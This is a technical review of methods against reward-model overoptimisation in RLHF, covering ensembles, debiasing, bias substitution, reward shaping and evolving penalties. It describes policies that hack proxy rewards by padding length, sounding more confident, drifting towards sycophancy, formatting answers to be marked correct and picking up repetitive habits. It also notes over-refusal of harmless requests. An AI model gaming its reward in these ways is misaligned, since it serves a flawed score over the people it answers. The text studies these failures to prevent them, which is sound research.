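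The list format is the most instructive case because annotators showed no preference for it. Label noise in these data can't have created the bias, and more labels of the same kind might not remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but that far from the training data all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend uncertainty measures that depend explicitly on distance from the preference data. A KL penalty similarly penalizes distance from the reference policy, which may be why it combined so well with ensembles.

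### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Training and running five large reward models takes a lot of compute, and most developers can't pretrain five language models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one network with three final layers, each producing a score, and took the lowest. With a 1.3B policy, 1.3B proxies and a 6.7B gold model, this achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models and used much less memory. The shared network needed only one pass through the data, while the separate models were each trained for three.

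Three final layers on a shared network can differ only in how they weight the network's features. If the network has no feature for factual accuracy, none of their scores can reflect it. Longer training may also make the layers more alike, because the Bradley-Terry loss usually has a single best set of final-layer weights when the features are fixed. The three separate models used for comparison also shared a pretrained model, which made them an easier baseline to match.

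Weight averaging combines several reward models into one. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, fine-tunes the models from the same language model and averages each parameter across them. For a linear model, this would be the same as averaging the scores, and it is often a good approximation for models that stay close to their common starting point. It fails for models with different pretraining seeds because their internal units have no common order, so averaging would mix unrelated features. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, WARM therefore covers only fine-tuning ensembles, which were less effective in their experiments than ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

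Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds of RLHF and found that neither ensembles nor weight averaging did better than a single proxy reward model retrained on the data from all rounds.

An ensemble of reward models from different developers would be more varied than one whose members differ only in random seed, but the tests of finished models described earlier suggest that the benefit would depend on which bias is involved. Reward models differ in how they score emojis, so an ensemble would cancel part of that error. But most give higher scores to bold type and lower scores to expressions of doubt, so an ensemble would keep both biases.

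## Training experiments on removing length bias and other spurious features

Combining reward models does not remove a bias they share, so many researchers have tried to keep the bias out of a single reward model or remove it afterwards. Most of their methods reduce the measured bias. It is harder to tell whether the trained policy improves, because a policy that can no longer increase its reward through length may do so through something else.

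### Changing the training pairs

RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training pairs in which one answer belongs to a different prompt, and a rule labels that answer as the loser. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong prompt then loses to a short answer to the right one, so length and formatting predict the labels less well. The method comes with a proof that this removes the influence of such features on the label. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the proof assumes a particular causal graph and assumes that an answer to another prompt always loses.

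These pairs may also stop helping early in training. Once the reward model scores an off-topic answer 5 points below an on-topic one, the pair adds only 0.007 to the Bradley-Terry loss, so it hardly affects how the model treats length.

Ties don't have this problem. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses a language model to write counterfactual answers. Some pairs differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. Others differ mainly in spurious features, and Crome labels them as ties. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels. It is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2, so it always penalizes a gap that the spurious feature causes. Crome's weak point is the language model's rewriting, as in the editing tests described earlier.

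### Separating quality from length inside the network

ODIN (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two final layers on a shared network. Training strengthens the correlation between response length and one layer's score, and weakens it for the other layer. Developers discard the length layer before reinforcement learning.

If quality correlates with length, a reward score that is uncorrelated with length can't be fully accurate. When the true correlation between quality and length is 0.3, such a score can correlate with quality at no more than $\sqrt{1-0.3^2} \approx 0.95$, which is a small loss. When the true correlation is 0.7, the maximum is 0.71.

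ODIN also requires the developer to name the feature in advance. Three other methods try to filter out spurious features without naming them. InfoRM (Miao and colleagues, 2024) compresses the network's hidden state $h$ into a smaller code $z$ and computes the reward from $z$ alone. It trains the code to maximise

$$I(z; r) - \lambda\, I(h; z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $r$ is the preference signal. The code has to predict preferences while keeping as little else as possible.

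*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which uses a "causal" code that determines the reward and a "non-causal" code for everything else. A decoder has to reconstruct $h$ from both codes together, so the network can't discard information. A further layer, the adversary, is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal code. Its training signal reaches the rest of the network with the sign reversed, which trains the network to make the adversary's predictions worse.

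*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BNRM, which computes the reward as $r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$. Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly an answer shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative, and the training objective pushes most values of both close to zero. This is meant to keep a few meaningful factors and suppress spurious ones.

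None of these three objectives specifies which features are spurious. If length predicts the labels, a code that keeps length predicts preferences better, and a sparse model is likely to give length one of its few large weights. CausalRM's adversary may even work against its purpose. It removes whatever predicts preferences from the non-causal code, but the decoder still needs that information, so length has to go into the causal code. These methods can be expected to remove only weak or accidental correlations.

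These methods nevertheless did well in tests of the finished reward models. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in a training set. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, it is the preferred one 94% of the time, so training on these pairs encourages a standard reward model to give the phrase a bonus. On test pairs where the phrase was uninformative, the standard model scored 11.4 points lower than a version trained on clean data, InfoRM 4.0 points lower and CausalRM 1.7 points lower. The paper describes this as a test of sycophantic bias, but it measures sensitivity to a stock opening rather than to agreement with the user.

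Duan and colleagues tested for length bias on the hard part of RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. The correlation between score and length was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for BNRM, both built on a 2B model. Because the longer answer in these pairs is always the worse one, even 0.123 probably means that BNRM scores longer answers too highly.

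### Subtracting the effect of a feature

Developers can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features of an answer, such as its length and how confident it sounds, each shifted to average zero. A linear regression over the audit distribution splits the score into the contributions of these features and a remainder:

$$r = g_1\phi_1 + \dots + g_K\phi_K + r_{\text{rest}}$$

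To remove feature $i$, one subtracts its term:

$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Repeating the regression on the corrected scores gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature $i$ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Fein and colleagues' hidden-state correction is a variant of this method. R-DPO, a DPO variant for length, has the same ideal optimum as subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token.

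The result depends on which answers go into the regression. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 1.0 and 1.1, while two answers to another prompt have 300 and 400 words and score 3.0 and 3.1. Within each prompt, an extra 100 words adds 0.1 points. A line fitted to all four answers has a slope of 0.82 points per 100 words, mostly because answers to the second prompt score higher overall, and that difference between prompts has no effect on training. Subtracting 0.82 points per 100 words from the scores leaves a penalty of 0.72 points per 100 words within each prompt, so a policy trained on the corrected scores would learn to write short answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend avoiding this problem by estimating the coefficient from how far each answer's length and score are from the averages for its prompt.

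Something similar seems to happen with the method of Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models on AlpacaEval and reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlation became negative for all four recent models, and for three of them it was larger in absolute value than before the correction. On a set of school maths problems, the correlation after correction was positive for all five models. When the corrected models were used to choose the best of several answers, some results improved, but in two cases quality fell by more than sampling noise could explain.

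The regression's length coefficient can also change sign with the audit set if the score depends nonlinearly on length. In one of the paper's simulations, lowering the audit set's average length by 1.5 standard deviations changed the estimated coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction would add a bonus for length.

### How removing length can raise confidence

Even a correctly estimated coefficient does not guarantee a better policy. Take two spurious features, length and confident wording, both with standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's answers. Longer answers tend to contain more caveats, so let the correlation between the two features be −0.5. The reward model gives one point per standard deviation of each:

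$$r = \phi_{\text{length}} + \phi_{\text{confidence}}$$

The optimal policy again weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the features have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $c$ is the vector of their coefficients in the reward, completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi + \tfrac{1}{\beta}c^\top\phi \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-m) + \text{constant}, \qquad m = \Sigma c/\beta$$

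So the optimal policy's answers have the same spread as before but a new mean, $m$. With $\beta = 1$:

| | Mean length | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal policy, original reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal policy, length removed | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing length from the reward doubles the increase in confidence, although the reward model's coefficient for confidence stays the same. The length bonus had limited this increase because longer answers hedge more. The policy's answers also become shorter than the reference policy's, even though the reward doesn't favor brevity, because confident answers tend to be short. In general, removing a length coefficient $a$ changes mean confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence.

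Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. It requires spurious features to be correlated with each other, and they measured one such correlation. They examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster at fault in every case they used. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Training a policy to give short answers might therefore also train it to flatter. When the researchers asked the same models for only a verdict, they found no reliable link between siding with the poster and length.

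### Six outcomes and four indistinguishable policies

The paper classifies a correction by comparing the optimal policies before and after it. One question is whether the gold reward changed, and the other is whether any spurious feature besides the targeted one changed its average:

| Gold reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | successful mitigation | contaminated success |
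| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

A feature counts as spurious here if the expected gold reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other features. Length often fails this condition because long answers can be more complete. A shift to relying on length would then not count as substitution, so the classification tends to undercount substitution.

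The central theorem states that no score computed on an audit distribution can separate successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluators know the gold reward of every answer. To see why, extend the example with a third feature, correctness, which is the gold reward. The reward model gives one point per standard deviation of correctness as well. Correctness is uncorrelated with confidence, but its correlation with length depends on the reference policy. Here are four reference policies, again with $\beta = 1$ (the proof uses slightly different numbers):

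| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Mean confidence, before → after | Mean correctness, before → after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | overcorrection |

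A benchmark built on a fixed set of answers depends only on those answers, their features, their gold rewards and their scores before and after the correction. The four cases differ only in the reference policy, so the benchmark gives the same result for all four, whatever formula it uses. This is consistent with the mismatch Malik and colleagues found between benchmark scores and PPO results.

The proof works only if the audit answers come from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they are samples from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, an auditor can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and by $e^{r'/\beta}$ to estimate both optimal policies without training either. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The theorem also shows only that a good audit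 score can go with a bad outcome, not how often it does.

A correction can also change the spread of the scores, and therefore the optimisation pressure. Accuracy on pairs does not measure this change. In the second row of the table, removing length increases the variance of the scores over the reference policy's answers from 1.4 to 2.0, because length had partly offset the other two features.

A companion theorem shows that measuring the gold reward and every spurious feature on the policies trained before and after the correction is always enough to identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but it leads to concrete advice. Developers should run best-of-$n$ or a short reinforcement-learning run with the corrected reward model, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers. They should also report how the spread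 of the scores changed and repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different model family.

The condition is hard to meet in practice, because somebody has to supply the gold reward and a policy can always shift towards a feature that nobody listed. False alarms are also likely. With 95% confidence bands and ten independent features that haven't changed, at least one will appear to have shifted 40% of the time. The paper deliberately uses a criterion that flags too many cases rather than too few.

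### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from the 8B Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths.

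| | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answer has the higher stated confidence (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 56% | 41% |

The AUROC in the third row is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty must have caused the changes. There was no significant change in how often the policy gave in when a user disagreed, despite the link between length and flattery in the Reddit data.

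The rise in confidence fits the two-feature example. In Fein and colleagues' tests, this Skywork model heavily penalised correct answers that began with an expression of doubt. A policy that has to save tokens can drop its caveats, which also raises its score from the reward model.

The experiment does not show that the shift towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a question, which would hurt free-form answers more than four-option multiple-choice answers. Under the taxonomy, the result is harmful substitution whatever the cause, because confidence rose and accuracy fell, but part of the damage may be overcorrection.

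The Skywork model may also have had little length bias to remove. In Fein and colleagues' tests, it had only a weak preference for longer answers to everyday instructions, and it gave lower scores to padded maths solutions. At $\lambda = 8$, cutting an answer from 204 to 170 tokens earns 2.7 points, regardless of its content. The experiment is better evidence about the side effects of a strong length penalty than about the effects of correcting a real bias by the right amount.

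### Results from trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish successful mitigation:

| Evidence on the policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Gold reward falls in at least one setting | 5 |
| Gold reward rises, but other spurious features are not adequately tracked | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in gold reward | 13 |

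None of the 30 measured confidence in the resulting policy's answers. Two of the five works in the first row are there because of the paper's own repeat tests. One of these two is the hidden-state correction, which Lamparth and Fein had themselves helped develop. It still improved the chosen answers for four of five reward models.

The methods may still work, since these counts show only that evidence is missing. Twelve works report better policies, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly more confident wording in exchange for better answers. Under the taxonomy, this outcome is a contaminated success, although the policy does improve as measured by the gold reward.

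CausalRM, which the review does not cover, has some of the better results on trained policies. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO and measured the share of correct final answers, so the policies could not raise their scores by changing their style. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column covers five maths benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Policy on GSM8K and MATH | Policy on other benchmarks |
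|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM's policy beats the standard one by 6.2 points on the first two benchmarks. But GoalRM's policy beats it by 4.7 points, and GoalRM only trains the network to distinguish preferred from rejected answers more sharply, without isolating spurious features. So only the remaining 1.5 points can be credited to separating causal from non-causal features.

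InfoRM's collapse is more striking because it was only 1.8 points less accurate on pairs than the standard reward model, yet its policy ended up 19 points worse than the starting policy on the first two benchmarks. During training, its predicted reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, which is overoptimisation. InfoRM was designed to prevent reward hacking, but here it made the problem much worse. That may not be typical, since in Duan and colleagues' experiments PPO with InfoRM barely changed the performance of two other policies. In both papers, the InfoRM results come from developers of a competing method, who may have tuned InfoRM less carefully than their own.

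On dialogue, a language model judge preferred CausalRM's policy in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy in 12%, and the rest were ties. The difference is large, but a judge biased towards confident wording would count a shift towards such wording as an improvement.

The results for BNRM are weaker than they look. Duan and colleagues trained two 8B policies with PPO and report average gains over the starting models of 12.15 and 6.57 points on eight benchmarks. The individual scores in the same table give different averages:

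| Policy | Starting average as printed | Starting average from the eight scores | After PPO with BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.83 | 67.51 | 74.98 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.68 | 62.08 | 62.25 |

The actual gains are therefore about 7.5 points for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods did better than BNRM. Nearly all of the first policy's gain comes from TriviaQA, which rose from 33% to 72%, and Race, a reading test, which rose from 67% to 83%. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 0.6 points. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is very unlikely to have taught the model enough new facts to explain the TriviaQA result, so the model probably learned to give answers in a form that is marked correct.

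Two human experts also compared the first BNRM policy with its starting model on 50 prompts. They preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31% of the time. Fifty prompts are too few to make this difference reliable. The comparison also does not isolate BNRM's contribution, because it did not include a policy trained on a standard reward model.

### When people want long answers

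A preference for longer answers is sometimes correct. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that removing length bias across the board harms performance on prompts where people want long answers. The paper is one of the five works in which Lamparth and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. The fall occurred in a baseline that balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data.

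A uniform length correction can damage even a perfect reward model. Suppose half of all prompts ask for detailed explanations, where each extra 100 words is worth 1 point to readers, and half ask for simple facts, where extra words make no difference. If answers to both kinds have the same range of lengths, a regression of reward on length over all answers gives a slope of 0.5 points per 100 words. After this slope is subtracted, the reward model gives only half the deserved credit for detail on the first kind of prompt and deducts 0.5 points per 100 words on the second. Average scores no longer depend on length, so the correction would pass an audit that checks only the average.

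Centring the scores on each prompt's average doesn't help, because the error comes from using one length coefficient for all prompts. A developer would have to estimate how much length people want for each kind of prompt, which takes more data than estimating a single coefficient.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest a test for whether a harmful correction was merely too strong. The developer subtracts only a fraction of the feature's effect, trains or selects with several different fractions, and compares the gold rewards. If some fraction gives a higher gold reward than the uncorrected scores, the developer can use it. If the gold reward falls steadily as the fraction increases, the feature carried information about quality, or was tied to something that does, and a weaker correction will still do harm, though less of it.

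## Training experiments on reward shaping

Developers can also keep a flawed reward model and change the reward they compute from its scores, which is called reward shaping. Reinforcement-learning researchers first used reward shaping to speed up learning, and their main theorem describes which changes to the reward do not alter the optimal policy.

### Shaping that preserves the optimal policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every situation $s$ the policy can be in. When the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

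$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training nearly always uses $\gamma = 1$, as Yang and colleagues note, and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far.

Suppose the potential is 0.2 for the prompt alone, 0.6 after one sentence, 0.9 after two and, as the theorem requires, 0 once the answer ends. The extra rewards are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. Every other answer to this prompt also gets −0.2 in total, because the intermediate potentials cancel and only $-\Phi(x)$ remains. This shaping therefore adds a constant per prompt, which does not affect the optimal policy. If one treats the whole answer as a single action, the shaping adds only this constant.

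Other bonuses are less safe. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the agent kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race. A potential-based bonus can't cause this at $\gamma = 1$, because returning to an earlier situation cancels any bonus the agent gained since leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

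The theorem also implies that potential-based shaping can't fix reward hacking. If the optimal policy exploits the reward model, it still does so after shaping. Most shaping in RLHF therefore changes the goal on purpose.

### Flattening high scores

Several methods pass each score through an increasing function that flattens out at the top. This keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-$n$ picks the same answer, but it changes the result of training under a KL penalty.

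Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a function from a stated goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, and they want the policy to give each answer in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}$. Since the optimal policy for a reward $u$ weights each answer by $e^{u/\beta}$, the reward has to be $u = \log P(\text{good})$. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is

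$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score. Subtracting it is essential, because a curved function would otherwise treat prompts differently depending on the constant that preference data leave undetermined.

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference answer 99% of the time and a second answer 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10, although few readers would notice the difference between them. Training on the transformed reward multiplies those odds by 1.01.

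The transformation also changes how scores from several reward models combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum. If the two judgements are independent, the transformed scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good in both respects. That probability is 1.8 times as high for the first answer.

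Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at every KL level. One of their two measures favours the transformed reward, because both use the 85th percentile of the reference policy's answers. The transformation uses it as the reference score for helpfulness, and the measure counts a win when an answer beats that percentile under a larger reward model. The other measure, in which PaLM 2 compares answers with random ones from the reference policy, doesn't have this problem.

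### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to one from the reference policy. They average this over ten reference answers by default, though using one worked about as well.

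| Lead over the reference answer | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6.00 | 0.002 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

Increasing a lead from 2 to 6 raises the PAR reward by only 0.12. PAR and the log-sigmoid differ mainly for low inputs, where the log-sigmoid keeps falling and PAR levels off.

PAR follows two design rules that Fu and colleagues propose. The first is that the reward should be bounded, because PPO's critic has trouble predicting very large rewards. The second is that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Training starts at a lead of about zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. A version shifted to the right, which starts flat, learned more slowly and later led to reward hacking. (Their theorem on the first rule adds little. It bounds the variance of the discounted sum of rewards by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which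 is a million at the $\gamma = 0.999$ they used.)

They compared PAR with seven other methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. DeepSeek-V3 judged the final policies against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
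| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Standardising by the running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| ODIN | 0% | 3,672 |
| Regularised reward model | 0% | 1,868 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaling to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping bounds the reward, as in the first design rule, but it may have failed because the bounds depend on a running mean and can rise with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce reward hacking.

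With a win rate of 0.1%, the raw-reward baseline had collapsed completely. All the methods used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw reward. Part of PAR's lead may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum came second, and at any given moment it is linear. If the scores span 20 points, it has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1.

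PAR has a similar effect, but its size depends on the lead. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at a lead of 0 and 0.0025 at a lead of 6, so for answers with leads near 6, PAR at $\beta = 0.005$ is locally equivalent to the raw reward at $\beta = 2$. Penalising high leads more heavily is sensible because the highest scores are the least reliable. In these experiments, the reward model's estimated preference matched the judged win rate up to about 0.8 and became unreliable beyond that.

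But a preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4, where the sigmoid is still rising. At $\beta = 0.005$, the optimal policy under PAR multiplies the odds of an answer with a lead of 6 against one with a lead of 2 by more than 10 billion. So the optimal policy can still exploit the reward model, and PAR helps mainly by slowing the approach to that policy during training. Fu and colleagues describe its benefit in similar terms. PAR kept the win rate high through a second pass over the data, while the two closest competing methods declined, so stopping at the right moment matters less. PAR had a limited effect on the best checkpoint.

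In further tests on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, PPO collapsed with the raw reward but not with PAR for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-4B-Base, neither version collapsed and PAR made little difference. Two of the researchers also compared 200 PAR answers with reference answers and preferred PAR's about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. This agreement supports the judge's reliability, but the test didn't compare PAR with the raw reward. All the models had at most 9B parameters, all the tasks were dialogue, and DPO often did as well or better.

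### Why GRPO cancels some shaping

If every reward in a GRPO group changes from $r_i$ to $a r_i + b$ with $a > 0$, the group mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, so the advantages stay the same:

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

A sigmoid compresses some gaps more than others, so it does change the advantages:

| Leads of three answers | Advantages from raw scores | Advantages from PAR |
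|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | −1.38, 0.41, 0.96 |
| 5, 6, 7 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.37, 0.36, 1.00 |

In the first group, training on raw scores makes the middle answer less likely, while training on PAR makes it more likely. In the second group, all three PAR rewards lie between 0.993 and 0.999, yet their advantages are as large as those in the first group. Dividing by the standard deviation has undone the levelling-off that was supposed to protect the policy.

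This may explain why PAR helped less with GRPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the proxy reward rose. With PAR, it fell only to about 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO having no critic for PAR to stabilise. Both explanations fit the results, and running GRPO without the division would help to separate them.

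### Penalties and limits

A transformation uses only the score, so two answers that score 6 get the same transformed reward even if only one deserves that score. To tell them apart, developers have to use other information, and the simplest is the answer's length.

Yang and colleagues describe several length penalties for reasoning models. DAPO, a 2025 training method, deducts nothing up to a threshold length and progressively more beyond it. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to answers longer than a cutoff and lowers the cutoff each round. A discount factor below 1 would also favour short answers. At the first token, $\gamma = 0.999$ multiplies the final reward by 0.91 for a 100-token answer and by 0.37 for a 1,000-token one. Discounting works for rewards of 0 or 1, but reward-model scores have an arbitrary zero point and can be negative, and discounting a negative score would favour long answers.

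These penalties block only one way of getting undeserved reward. In the Llama experiment described earlier, a strong length penalty made the policy's answers more confident and less accurate.

Another approach is to stop rewarding increases in a score once it has passed the range in which it is useful. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) applies this to rewards made of several components, each with its own limit. During training, a multiplier adjusts each component's weight according to whether the policy has passed that component's limit. This prevents overoptimisation if the limits are right, but finding them requires a measure of true quality. The reward model's errors remain beyond the limits, and a policy may also reach the same permitted score in a worse way.

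Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to penalise the exploited features. After RLHF, they train a new network to distinguish the trained policy's answer from four answers by the starting model. A network that does this perfectly has learned the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, up to a constant per prompt. This log-ratio shows what RLHF in effect rewarded. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses internal activations as a small number of active features, then splits this reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from those features.

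Beigi and colleagues find the harmful features using roughly 100 to 500 answers already known to be hacked. They flag a feature if it adds reward on these answers and its average contribution is at least two standard deviations above normal. During further training, they can then drop the flagged features from the reward, subtract them, or cap their total contribution with an adaptive multiplier. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the policy on its own cleanest answers.

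In a simulation with a known gold reward, ordinary PPO reached a gold reward of 3.52 and a proxy reward 1.86 points higher. Subtracting the flagged features raised the gold reward to 4.38 and cut the gap between the two rewards to 0.41. InfoRM, the best of the other methods, reached a gold reward of 3.95 with a gap of 1.08. In a separate test of excessive caution, subtraction reduced the refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

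The comparison favours IR³ because it had labelled examples of the behaviour being tested. The paper also overstates how well IR³ reconstructs the reward. It claims a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but the rank correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89. More importantly, the repaired reward is still a learned score. Fixing known exploits removes one cause of overoptimisation, but a longer training run could still exploit the score's remaining errors.

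### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for new exploits while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above their group's average, since those are the ones that training reinforces. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, written as a description that a judge can check on a single answer. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

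$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties the answer triggers})$$

Dynalize removes a penalty from the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more. It runs the search in the background, so policy training doesn't have to pause.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35B Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks whose outputs no program can check. For counselling, they used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences and tested the Qwen model on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy conversations scored from 1 to 6. For creative writing, they used a public reward model and a benchmark scored out of 100.

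| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while benchmark results fell. The policy also became repetitive. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum used as the source of the writing prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

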